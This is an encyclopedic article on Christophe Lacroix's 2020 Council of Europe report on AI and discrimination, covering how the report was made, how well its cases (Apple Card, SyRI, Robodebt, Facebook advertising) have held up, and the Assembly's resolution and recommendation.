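# Christophe Lacroix's Council of Europe report on AI and discrimination

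## Christophe Lacroix and the making of the report, 2019 to September 2020

In September 2020 a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe published a report by Christophe Lacroix, a Belgian socialist member of parliament, on how artificial intelligence (AI) causes discrimination and what states should do about it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It had 47 member states at the time and now has 46. Lacroix (2020) argued in *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* that automated decisions about jobs, credit and welfare were already harming women, minorities and poor people, and that legislators had a duty to act. In October 2020 the Assembly adopted the two short texts that came with the report, Resolution 2343 and Recommendation 2183.

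Neither text is legally binding. The Assembly (PACE) is made up of members of national parliaments and, unlike the European Parliament, cannot make law. It can take a position, which its members may take back to parliaments that do make law, and it can make proposals to the member governments. Occasionally a proposal has a major effect. The encyclopedia article *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe* lists a blueprint for the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that every member state must respect, among the Assembly's main achievements.

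### How the Assembly produces a report

A report begins with a motion, about a page long, in which some members ask the Assembly to look into a subject. The Assembly refers the motion to one of its committees, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur hears experts, writes an explanatory memorandum and drafts the texts that the Assembly might adopt. After the committee votes on the drafts, they go to the full Assembly or to its Standing Committee, a smaller body that can act on the Assembly's behalf.

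The committee voted only on the draft texts, which take up three of the 20 pages in Lacroix's report. The memorandum, which contains all the cases and the reasoning, is in his name alone.

The drafts were of two kinds. A resolution states the Assembly's own position, and this one addressed mainly states and national parliaments. A recommendation of the Assembly is a request to the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member governments and takes the organisation's decisions. (The Committee of Ministers issues recommendations too, but those are non-binding texts to governments.)

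### Lacroix's career and his other statements on AI

Lacroix, born in 1966, trained as a historian and belongs to Belgium's French-speaking Socialist Party. He represented Liège in the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament, from 2012 to 2014. He was a senator in 2014 and a minister in the government of Wallonia, Belgium's southern region, from 2014 to 2017, then returned to the Chamber in June 2019. The biography he supplied to the OECD gives his ministerial portfolio as budget, civil service, administrative simplification, energy and climate, and lists him as mayor of Wanze.

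He joined the Assembly in January 2018. According to PACE's record of his mandates, *Mr Christophe LACROIX (Belgium, SOC)*, he began on the legal affairs committee and spent a few weeks of early 2019 on its sub-committee on AI and human rights. He then moved to the Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination, where he served from 1 March 2019 until September 2024. Much of his work there concerned LGBTI people. On 25 January 2022 he presented a report on alleged violations of their rights in the South Caucasus (PACE, 2022) and became the committee's general rapporteur on LGBTI rights, a post he held until March 2024.

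Lacroix has continued to speak about AI in the Assembly, mostly about dangers other than discrimination. In a debate on autonomous weapons in January 2023, he asked whether states want "fully autonomous robots to kill humans" and called such weapons a threat to the Council of Europe's values. PACE's *Mr Christophe LACROIX*, a list of his speeches, also includes one from June 2023 on digital banking, which is closer to the theme of unequal access but is not about AI. In it he described his 86-year-old father, whose bank branch had closed, as a hostage to the banks.

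His fullest statement dates from 18 April 2024, when the Assembly debated the draft of the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. According to the PACE (2024) transcript, he called AI an unprecedented source of progress so long as it rests on democratic values, transparency and explanation, and complained that the draft was lax towards private companies. Much of the speech dealt with political manipulation, including what he described as a proven influence on the Brexit vote, and with autonomous weapons, including allegations that the Israeli army had used AI to select targets in Gaza. He did not mention his own report or biased decisions about jobs, credit or welfare.

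Lacroix rejoined the sub-committee on AI in October 2024. On 1 October 2026 he told the Assembly that he believed neither that robots would destroy millions of jobs nor that AI would sort everything out by itself. He said the steam engine, electricity and computing had all transformed human labour without making it disappear.

Lacroix has kept one conviction since 2020. The draft resolution in his report contains a warning that legislators "must not hide behind the complexities of AI", and in 2024 he was still asking what politicians are for if they let opaque systems decide for citizens.

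### From the motion to the committee's vote

The idea for the report came from PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2019), a motion of 22 January 2019 that also gave the report its title. Its first signatory was Damien Thiéry, a Belgian liberal. Lacroix was one of 24 signatories, of whom 13 sat with the liberals, nine with the socialists and two with the centre-right. They wrote that machine learning works from existing data and so tends to reproduce discriminatory outcomes. They wanted the Assembly to identify the main risks and good practices and to draw up "specific and concrete proposals addressed to member States", but did not mention a treaty.

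The Assembly referred the motion to the equality committee on 12 April 2019, six weeks after Lacroix had joined it. He was rapporteur by September, and the committee held a first hearing in Paris on 12 September. There, according to PACE's news item, he announced "a basic international framework" for AI, founded on ethical principles, non-discrimination, equality and solidarity, which was a good deal more than the motion had requested.

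Two experts spoke. Alice Coucke, a machine-learning scientist at the Paris company Snips, traced bias to three sources: common datasets that underrepresent some groups, the prejudices of the people who label the data, and historical records that reflect years of social inequality. Aydan Iyigüngör of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises the European Union, discussed how to detect bias. An auditor can test a system with artificial profiles, such as two job applicants who differ only in sex, and compare the results. The auditor can also work out which data contributed most to an outcome, which helps to expose proxies, such as postcodes, that stand in for a characteristic they correlate with.

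Coucke's account of where bias comes from is close to the memorandum's, and Lacroix cited her presentation in a passage on why women leave technology companies. He used less of Iyigüngör's practical advice. Lacroix called for audits and for bias testing before and after a system goes into use, but he described neither of her methods, so a government that wanted to follow his recommendations would have had to look elsewhere for how to do it.

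The report's public-sector evidence came from the second hearing, on 4 December 2019. The witness, Christiaan van Veen, directed a project on the digital welfare state at New York University and advised the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty. In a footnote, Lacroix credits him with the examples in the chapter on public authorities, which are mostly welfare systems in Europe and Australia. Lacroix added at least one later case, the British exam-grading scandal of August 2020. He concluded from these examples that such systems had been introduced with little debate, so governments should notify parliament before using them and record their use in a public register. He wrote that members of parliament don't need expertise in AI to understand what is at stake.

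Lacroix still had to decide what to count as AI, and for this he relied on two presentations to a parliamentary group at the OECD in February 2020. He reasoned that a definition covering all computer code would include every word processor, while one tied to existing techniques would soon be out of date. He therefore proposed to regulate systems by what they do, and made automated decision-making his subject, "in particular" where it uses machine learning. Under this approach, a crude scoring formula can fall under the same rules as a neural network if it decides who gets a job interview.

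The committee adopted both drafts unanimously on 11 September 2020, and the report came out on 29 September.

### The legal terms

Lacroix's legal proposals assume familiarity with some terms from discrimination law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, as when an employer rejects applicants because they are women. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a lender might offer worse terms in certain postcodes where most residents belong to one minority. Even if the lender never recorded anyone's ethnic origin, it may have to justify the rule.

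Lacroix therefore insisted that national law cover both kinds. Some countries forbid collecting ethnic data, but an algorithm can still infer ethnic origin from a postcode, a parent's country of birth or a person's searches. The inference may be wrong. In an example from the report, an advertiser that hides housing offers from people interested in "hijab fashion" will exclude some who are not Muslim. To protect such people, he wanted a ban on discrimination by association, which means treating someone worse because of a real or supposed link with a protected group. He took this point from the Oxford scholar Sandra Wachter. He also wanted the list of protected characteristics to stay open so that a court could add to it.

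Proving discrimination is harder, because a rejected applicant usually cannot see how the system works, and the company that owns it may treat the details as a trade secret. Lacroix recommended the shared burden of proof from the EU's equality directives, under which a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination and the other side must then prove that there was none. This was already law in EU countries, but it would have been a bigger step for some of the Council of Europe's other members, which the directives do not bind. The rule also helps only people who have some facts to begin with, and Lacroix noted that people cannot know which online advertisements they are not being shown. As part of his answer, he asked states to give equality bodies the powers and money to support AI cases. These are national public institutions, such as Unia in Belgium, that promote equality and help victims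 of discrimination.

### Seven reports and one call for a binding instrument

While Lacroix was working on his report, the governments were separately considering a treaty. On 11 September 2019, the day before his first hearing, the Committee of Ministers approved the terms of reference of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which was made up of government representatives and started work that November. It was to consult widely and examine whether a legal framework for the design, development and application of AI was feasible, and what it might contain. A year later, the ministers approved CAHAI's progress report and asked the committee for a feasibility study, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *COE Parliamentarians Call for Democratic Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

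PACE's political affairs committee tabled *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2019), a motion requesting a consolidated position with proposals "by all concerned committees", two days before the Assembly referred the discrimination motion. The political affairs committee's motion led to seven reports, including Lacroix's. The Standing Committee met by videoconference on 22 October 2020 to adopt a series of resolutions and recommendations on AI, according to *Council of Europe Shifts Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Plachta, 2020).

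Deborah Bergamini, an Italian from the centre-right group, wrote the report on democratic governance, which led to Resolution 2341. Boriss Cilevičs of Latvia covered policing and criminal justice, which led to Resolution 2342. *Council of Europe*, a note on the website AI-Regulation.com, lists that resolution's demands as a national legal framework, a register of all AI applications in the public sector, and human rights impact assessments that cover bias. Stefan Schennach of Austria covered labour markets, the subject of Resolution 2345. The press release in the Armenian newspaper Aravot (2020) mentions AI literacy for all and a comprehensive European legal instrument that would also protect social rights at work.

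The other three were more specialised. Olivier Becht of France covered brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine, and whether they call for new human rights. Ziya Altunyaldız of Turkey examined the law on self-driving vehicles, and Selin Sayek Böke, also of Turkey, examined the medical, legal and ethical problems of AI in health care.

Because of this division of work, Lacroix wrote little about some of the most serious material, in fields where a biased system can deprive people of their liberty or harm their health. He wrote that he had "deliberately" concentrated on questions the other reports did not cover. He mentioned American software for predicting reoffending only briefly, because another committee was responsible for justice by algorithm, and he left medicine largely to Sayek Böke. His report deals mainly with recruitment, advertising, credit, welfare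 and the flow of information online. It therefore gives only part of the Assembly's view of AI and discrimination, although there is some overlap between the reports. Both Cilevičs's text and Lacroix's contain a call for a register of public-sector systems.

It also left the question of a treaty to Bergamini. PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the text of her resolution, calls on the states in CAHAI to work towards "a legally binding instrument", with an independent body to oversee compliance. In it, the Assembly declared companies' voluntary principles inadequate and included non-discrimination among the principles that the instrument should protect. Lacroix's drafts are milder. In the resolution, the Assembly observes only that international standards "also appear to be needed", and in the recommendation it asks the ministers to bear equality in mind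 when they assess whether a legal framework is necessary and feasible.

This outcome is odd for a rapporteur who had announced an international framework a year earlier, and whose memorandum still describes international regulation as especially important. He gave no reason. Fear of a divided vote seems unlikely, since Bergamini's stronger text also passed unanimously. Most probably he saw no need to repeat a demand that another committee was already making. Aravot's *PACE committee urges 'democratic governance' of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported the political affairs committee's call for a binding instrument on 9 September, two days before Lacroix's committee voted. Bergamini's resolution is therefore a better starting point than Lacroix's for tracing the later AI treaty back to the Assembly.

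## What the report found, and how its evidence has lasted

Lacroix argued that the use of AI was already causing discrimination in 2020, and he cited some twenty cases of very uneven strength. The cases about online advertising come closest to proof. The welfare cases mostly show error or intrusion rather than discrimination. A regulator later rejected the report's best-known accusation, which concerned the Apple Card. Australia's Robodebt turned out to be worse than he knew, but it involved no machine learning, and the findings against it concerned social security law.

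### What counted as AI

Lacroix based his proposals on what a system does, so they covered any automated process that selects or ranks. He also described AI itself, using a formula from an OECD presentation in which human intelligence is experience plus learning, and artificial intelligence is "big data" plus machine learning.

The formula would have excluded some of Lacroix's own evidence. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, dividing a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights in the year, so a law confined to machine learning would not have covered it. This is probably the best argument for regulating systems by their function, though Lacroix did not make it.

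Lacroix wrote in the appendix that all existing AI was "narrow", meaning that each system did a single defined task. This is now out of date, because the same model can write a letter, debug a program and sort job applications. The functional approach still mostly works, because an employer who has a chatbot rank applicants is running an automated selection process, whatever else the chatbot can do.

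It is less clear who should do the checking. Lacroix wanted designers to choose a suitable objective from the start and test for bias before release, which assumes that they know what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every decision that customers will use it for, so employers or welfare offices would have to do much of the checking. The appendix partly addresses this by tying the strictness of the safeguards to a system's "intended and foreseeable uses". Informal use is a bigger gap. If a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's file and then decides the claim herself, an omission in the summary may determine the outcome even though no automated process made the decision.

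### Companies

Facebook let housing advertisers hide their ads from people in chosen neighbourhoods, or from people with interests such as "Hispanic culture". In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with discrimination on grounds including race, religion, sex and disability. Although a charge is only an accusation, the exclusion options were part of the product. Lacroix reported that Facebook agreed to changes that would prevent such targeting.

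Bias can also arise when advertisers exclude nobody. Researchers found that Facebook's software showed vacancies for janitors and taxi drivers to a higher proportion of minority users, and vacancies for preschool teachers and secretaries to a higher proportion of women. Other research, which Carnegie Mellon University publicised in 2015, found that significantly fewer women than men saw advertisements for help in finding highly paid jobs. These studies measured a difference between groups, and most of the report's cases include no such measurement. A court would still have to consider whether the company could justify the difference before finding it unlawful.

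The report gives less evidence about Amazon. The company spent years developing software to vet job applicants, trained it on CVs received over ten years, and abandoned it because it showed gender bias. Lacroix described the case in three sentences, based on a Reuters article. He dated the decision to 2018, when the article appeared, although Reuters reported that Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. He gave no figures and did not say whether the tool had kept any woman from getting a job. The case is therefore good evidence that a large company can build a biased tool, but not that women lost work because of it. He also cited Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* on automated personality tests, which excluded applicants with mental health disorders using criteria that predicted job performance poorly.

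The Apple Card case has lasted badly. In November 2019 the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times that of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns. Many other customers then made similar complaints. Lacroix stated as fact that men had received limits many times higher than women "in an identical situation", and he opened his chapter on discriminatory results with a quotation from Jamie Heinemeier Hansson. In a footnote he cited a news article about an official investigation, but he did not tell readers that the question of discrimination was still open.

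Six months after Lacroix's report, the New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), which describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the card, issued by Goldman Sachs. The department found neither intentional discrimination nor a neutral-looking policy with an unlawful effect on women. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Many of the couples who complained had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit records differed, for instance because only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

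Lacroix had also used the card as an example of an algorithm whose designers could not explain its results. But for every decision that drew a complaint to the New York State Department of Financial Services, the bank was able to give the department its reasons, such as income, debt or missed payments. Customers had heard only that it was "just the algorithm". US law required the bank to give reasons when it refused credit, but not when it set a low limit. The department criticised this lack of transparency and a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing.

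This does not clear credit scoring in general. Because the analysis compared women and men with the same credit characteristics, it could not pick up a disadvantage that lay in the characteristics themselves. If couples have usually put the mortgage in the husband's name, the wife has a thinner credit record and may get a lower limit, and the comparison treats that difference as legitimate. The New York State Department of Financial Services itself warned that lawful scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, and that lenders test new models on data that may contain it. Lacroix makes much the same argument about historical data, and this would have been firmer ground for him than a viral complaint. (The card did later bring Goldman Sachs a $45 million penalty, but according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, a notice from the US consumer finance regulator, the bank's offence was to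 mislead customers about device financing and refunds.)

Two other private-sector cases were only suspicions. Several tax-return companies had allegedly used Google's advertising features to hide free filing options from people on low incomes. Lacroix's source for this is a press release whose title concerns discrimination on Facebook. He also wrote that some Belgian health insurers wanted to collect health data through smartphone apps, which raised an immediate privacy problem and might later lead to discrimination.

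Most of these cases are American, and he took most of them from newspapers, magazines, press releases and campaign groups. He cites even the experiment on Facebook's job advertisements from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. He acknowledged the American bias but answered that the same companies have customers on every continent, so their algorithms may discriminate in every Council of Europe state. That answer is fair for Facebook, which runs a similar advertising business in Europe, but weaker for the tax-filing allegations and the Apple Card, which concerned American taxpayers and an American bank.

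### Governments

The public-sector cases are mostly European, but Lacroix took nearly all of them from the committee's second hearing and cited few documents that a reader could check. He also presented them in a chapter on discriminatory results, though most of the facts in them concern accuracy or privacy.

SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud, compared data from several government databases. In a pilot project, the authorities matched the data of 63,000 people on low-income benefits, none of them suspected of anything, with records of water use to identify who lived alone. They found 42 cases of fraud, or one for every 1,500 people checked. Lacroix called this a success rate of "a mere 0,07%". The figure shows how many people's data the authorities searched for each fraud they found, which is relevant to privacy. It does not measure the system's accuracy, because it does not include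 how many people the system flagged wrongly. If the system had flagged 50 people and 42 of them had committed fraud, the rate would be the same.

The Hague District Court (2020) also ruled against the SyRI legislation on privacy grounds, holding that it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and the court concluded that such targeting may lead to discrimination and stigma. The system's secrecy made this risk harder to assess because it hampered the court's own review. Lacroix was careful to write only that the targeting "could amount to" discrimination.

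In Sweden, the authorities abandoned an automated system for jobseekers' activity reports in 2018 because 10 to 15% of its decisions were wrong. In Britain, about 2% of transactions each month produced incorrect results under Universal Credit, which combines six welfare benefits into one. With millions of transactions, that meant tens of thousands of errors a month. Lacroix did not break either figure down by sex, age, disability or ethnic origin, so neither can show discrimination. He argued, plausibly, that mistakes do most harm to those least able to contest them. His better evidence is that many people on Universal Credit lost benefits when they could not complete the online forms. If that happened more often to older or disabled people, it might well be indirect discrimination, but he gave no numbers for those groups.

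Poland's system sorted unemployed people into three categories, using registration data and a computer-based interview. Lacroix wrote that the Supreme Court had quashed it, but the ruling came from the Constitutional Tribunal, a separate court. He added that Austria had introduced a similar system in 2018, but did not describe any unequal result in either country. He did describe one in Britain, where an automated adjustment of exam grades in August 2020 particularly affected pupils from disadvantaged areas. It lowered 39.1% of pupils' grades in England, according to the *Guardian* headline he cited.

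### Robodebt

An Australian's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. Robodebt instead used the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the method. The system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income, and if they did not, the agency demanded money back.

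Suppose someone earns AUD 26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives AUD 1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed AUD 13,000 over the 13 fortnights without work. Her supposed debt is the benefit she would have lost if she had earned AUD 1,000 in each of those fortnights. If her employer had stated that she worked for only half the year, averaging over that half would have produced the correct AUD 2,000 a fortnight, but employers did not have to be that precise.

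In theory she could correct the record. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which contains extracts from the royal commission's report, explains why so many people did not. The demands went back up to five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some people logged on and confirmed their yearly income without knowing that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging. Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to check a file by hand, and checked about 20,000 files a year.

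Lacroix was right about how Australia's robodebt scheme worked but understated its scale. He wrote that thousands of people had wrongly lost payments and that the authorities had tried to claim back almost AUD 600 million. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least AUD 1.763 billion, nearly three times as much, from about 433,000 people, and had collected about AUD 751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund the money and paid a settlement of AUD 112 million. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another AUD 475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

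The royal commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a verdict that the Australian prime minister, Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day it was released. The scheme was illegal because the debts had no proper basis. It singled out people who had claimed benefits and did most damage to those with irregular earnings, but nobody needed to compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, to condemn it. The case supports Lacroix best on the burden of proof, because the state inferred that people owed money and left some of its poorest citizens to disprove it.

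Lacroix complained that governments introduced such systems without debate, and wanted them to notify parliament first. It later emerged that Australian government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing that proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Notifying parliament would have achieved little if officials had described the scheme in the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a stronger check, which was that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

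### News feeds and video recommendations

Lacroix gave a separate chapter to "information flows", meaning the news, videos and posts that algorithms select for each user. He feared that they spread extreme views and so encourage hatred of minorities. His main evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, who wrote a program to examine YouTube's recommendations during the 2016 US presidential election. Whether the program started from "Trump" or "Clinton", YouTube was far more likely to recommend videos that favoured Trump, and many of its recommendations expressed extreme views. Lacroix also cited Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in a newspaper essay that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about the flu vaccine led to conspiracy theories.

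This is the weakest evidence in the report. A program that records recommendations cannot show how many people followed them or changed their minds as a result. A bias towards one candidate, or towards ultramarathons, is also not discrimination. To support his claim, Lacroix needed evidence that recommendations increased hostility to particular groups, and he offered none. The footnotes for this passage seem to be in the wrong order. The one for Chaslot's work leads to an article about Evan Williams, a founder of Twitter, and the one for a quotation from Williams leads to an article about YouTube.

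### The four causes

Lacroix traced discrimination to four causes: data, the system's objective, the make-up of the teams that build it, and opacity. He supported these claims mainly with books and examples, and did not test the causes against each other.

Lacroix is most convincing on data. A machine-learning system looks for patterns in past decisions. If a company has mostly hired men, the system will associate features common in men's CVs with success, and may prefer them even when it has no data on applicants' sex. Missing data cause a different problem. Medical trials long excluded women, so a system trained on the results will have less information about women's bodies. More data can sometimes help, as when developers add photographs of people with darker skin to train facial recognition. Proxies can also make discrimination harder to measure. A state that records parents' country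 of birth instead of ethnic origin will miss minority families who have lived there for generations.

Even with good data, a system can discriminate because of what its designers have set it to maximise. Facebook offered advertisers a choice of goals, such as views, engagement or sales. If showing homes for sale mainly to white users brings more engagement, software that maximises engagement will show them mainly to white users, even without any instruction about race. Lacroix pointed out that designers can choose other goals, and that some Scandinavian newspapers had set their algorithms to offer readers a wide range of viewpoints.

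In policing, the choice of target can also distort the data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police send two patrols to the poorer one and one to the richer one. If each patrol records five offences, the poorer district will have ten on record and the richer one five. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep sending two-thirds of them to the poorer district, and software that favours the district with the most recorded crime will send even more. Each round of data then seems to confirm the last, which Lacroix called a "feedback loop". He noted that it also leaves white-collar crime and domestic violence in richer districts out of the record.

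Lacroix was less persuasive in arguing that a lack of diversity in technology companies "translates directly into discriminatory AI". His evidence shows that women and minorities face hostile workplaces, and that women leave technology companies in mid-career twice as often as men. He cites no comparison of the products of diverse and uniform teams. Robodebt better supports his advice to involve experts from outside engineering, because its designers consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare.

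According to the appendix, opacity arises because some machine-learning systems are too complex for people to follow and because some companies keep their methods secret. The two cases that investigators later examined most closely, the Apple Card and Robodebt, fit neither description well. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, could explain its decisions but had not told customers the reasons. Anyone could have followed Robodebt's arithmetic, but the debt notices did not show it.

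## The resolution, the recommendation and the governments' reply, October 2020 to September 2021

The Assembly adopted both of Lacroix's texts on 22 October 2020, changing little more than the wording of the committee's drafts. Because of the pandemic, the Standing Committee met by videoconference in place of the autumn session in Strasbourg. All Assembly members could speak, but only Standing Committee members could vote, according to PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020). PACE's *Minutes of the meeting held by videoconference* (2020) record that the resolution passed by 30 votes to none and the recommendation by 31 to none, with no abstentions.

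Nobody who voted objected to Lacroix's texts, but most of the committee's members did not vote. Agence Europe (2020), a Brussels news agency, lists the members as the Assembly's president, its 20 vice-presidents, and the heads of five political groups, 47 national delegations and nine committees. That makes 82 posts, although one person may hold more than one.

The debate gives little further evidence of what members thought of Lacroix's resolution and recommendation. They discussed his report together with those of Bergamini and Cilevičs, while Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the chair repeatedly had to ask delegates from both countries to return to the subject. The only request for a deletion concerned Bergamini's resolution. Cottier, a Swiss liberal, added a European example to Lacroix's mostly American ones, saying that Swiss media had just found that job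 searches on Facebook gave very different results depending on gender.

Lacroix told the meeting that an independent expert body should check every AI system for discrimination before anyone used it. He added that it was important for both texts to contain similar recommendations, but neither mentions such a body.

### What the Assembly asked for

In Lacroix's resolution, the Assembly "calls on" states and national parliaments to act, but only "invites" the organisations that develop and use AI to do so.

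The Assembly addressed its longest list of requests to the member states. It asked them to review their anti-discrimination laws so that these cover direct and indirect discrimination, and discrimination by association, when AI causes it. It also asked them to draw up "clear national legislation, standards and procedures" for AI systems that affect equality, and to give equality bodies the powers and resources to deal with such cases. The request for standards is very general and does not specify how large a difference in results between groups is acceptable, who should measure it or what should happen to an organisation that fails. A government could therefore claim to have complied by pointing to its existing equality law.

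The Assembly also asked the states to bring more women, girls and minorities into science and technology, and to work with industry on keeping them there. It asked them to support research into data bias and to promote digital literacy and access to digital tools. The career measures are reasonable equality policy, whatever their effect on AI. Digital literacy has a clearer link to Lacroix's cases, notably Universal Credit with its online forms.

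The resolution's requests to national parliaments are more concrete, and anyone can check whether a country has met them. It asks parliaments to hold regular debates on public authorities' use of AI, to make the government notify them before it deploys a system, and to require a public register of the systems in use. However, the resolution refers to "AI-based technologies" without the memorandum's broad definition, so a government could leave a scheme as simple as Robodebt off the register.

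The Assembly said developers and users should design systems with equality in mind and test them before deployment if they may affect fundamental rights. It also invited them to "consider building capacity for a human rights impact assessment framework". Such an assessment is a study of which rights a system could harm and how to prevent the harm. The invitation is only to consider building capacity, so a company could accept it in full without assessing any system.

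In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Assembly wrote that AI systems need rigorous tests before deployment and regular tests afterwards, but in paragraph 13 it asked organisations only for the tests before deployment. The omission matters because, as Lacroix pointed out in the memorandum, a system that continues to learn may start to behave in ways its developers did not expect.

### How the remedies would work for one person

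Suppose a welfare office uses software to score benefit claims for fraud risk, and an official refuses a claim because its score is high. The claimant's parents were born abroad, and she suspects this counted against her.

The claimant first has to find out that the office used software. The legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis points out in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2025), a study for the Council of Europe, that people who do not know this cannot suspect algorithmic discrimination. A public register would let the claimant or her adviser see that the system exists. But the Assembly did not specify what the register should contain, and an entry with only a name and a purpose would not show which data the system uses or whether anyone has tested it for bias. It also would not show that the office had used the system on her claim. A rule like Finland's, which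 requires authorities to tell people when they use automated decision-making in their case, would help her more. Belgium, Lacroix's own country, still had no comprehensive public register when Xenidis's study appeared.

Then she needs evidence about other people, because indirect discrimination concerns the effect of a rule on a group and she knows only her own result. An equality body could ask the office for its figures. If the figures showed that the office had refused 300 of 1,000 claimants with parents born abroad and 100 of 1,000 others, that would be a good start to a case.

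Whether the equality body gets the figures depends on its powers. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman can require public authorities to provide information, but authorities in some countries can leave such requests unanswered. When French campaigners used freedom of information law to ask about the family benefits agency's risk-scoring software, they received the code of old versions and a redacted list of variables. The Assembly wanted equality bodies to be "fully empowered" but did not mention a right to information or a right to sue without a named victim. Some equality bodies have the second right, which would spare the claimant from bringing the case herself.

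If the case reaches court and the judge accepts that the figures suggest discrimination, the welfare office has to respond under the shared burden of proof. It might show that the gap had a cause unrelated to origin, or that its criteria were a necessary and proportionate way to detect fraud. If nobody at the office can explain the scores, that now counts against the office. But Xenidis reports that courts sometimes demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden, so the claimant may never get that far. In the Belgian part of the study, Ine van Zeeland recommends that the law presume algorithmic bias, which would help people who have almost no means of proving it.

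The two EU directives that Lacroix offered as models would not protect every refused claimant. The first covers racial and ethnic discrimination and applies to social security, according to a European Commission staff document (2014), so the claimant in this example could use it. The second covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes most state benefits. A disabled man who thought the same software had penalised him for his disability would have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights. *Access to welfare and social security*, a chapter of a handbook on European non-discrimination law, explains that benefit payments can fall under the Convention's protection of property or private life. The European Court of Human Rights also shifts the burden of proof when an applicant presents strong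 enough evidence, but applicants must normally go through the national courts first.

Since 2020, data protection law has done more to help people get the first facts. In an Austrian case that Xenidis describes, a telephone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the assessment had used and how, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. The court had already held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily, so a similar argument might work against the welfare office. The resolution lists transparency among its ethical principles but contains no request for a right to an explanation.

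### The presumption of innocence

The Assembly referred three times in the resolution to the presumption of innocence, which requires the prosecution to prove the guilt of anyone charged with a criminal offence. Most benefit decisions involve no such charge, and a refusal does not make the claimant a suspect. A person who claims a disability allowance normally has to show that she meets the conditions, whether an official or a computer processes the form.

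Lacroix used the term "presumption of innocence" mainly because of SyRI and Robodebt. He wrote that the Dutch authorities had violated the presumption of innocence of tens of thousands of people by searching their data for signs of fraud. But a data search is not a criminal charge, and the court in The Hague relied on privacy instead. Robodebt is a closer fit because people had to disprove an allegation, but the principle at stake was the ordinary civil rule that whoever claims a debt has to prove it. The presumption of innocence does apply if an authority prosecutes someone for benefit fraud, or imposes a penalty so severe that human rights law treats it as criminal, and in those cases a risk score should not replace evidence.

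The term also complicates the resolution's main request on access to justice. In one sentence, the Assembly asked states to guarantee the presumption of innocence and to ensure that victims of discrimination do not face a disproportionate burden of proof. In a criminal trial for discrimination, the presumption protects the accused employer or official and makes the victim's allegation harder to prove. The EU directives exclude criminal proceedings from the shared burden of proof.

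Paragraph 5 of the resolution offered the basis for a better formulation. There the Assembly objected to the assumption "by default" that a machine has made the correct decision. It could have turned this objection into a rule that an authority must be able to support an automated finding with evidence if the person affected disputes it. That rule would protect people accused of owing money as well as people refused a benefit, without relying on a guarantee from criminal law.

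### Proposals that stayed in the memorandum

The resolution is weaker than Lacroix's memorandum on several points, including the burden of proof. He had recommended the EU's shared burden as a model, but the resolution omits it and calls only for the burden on victims not to be "disproportionate". A government outside the EU could therefore keep its existing rule and argue that it was proportionate.

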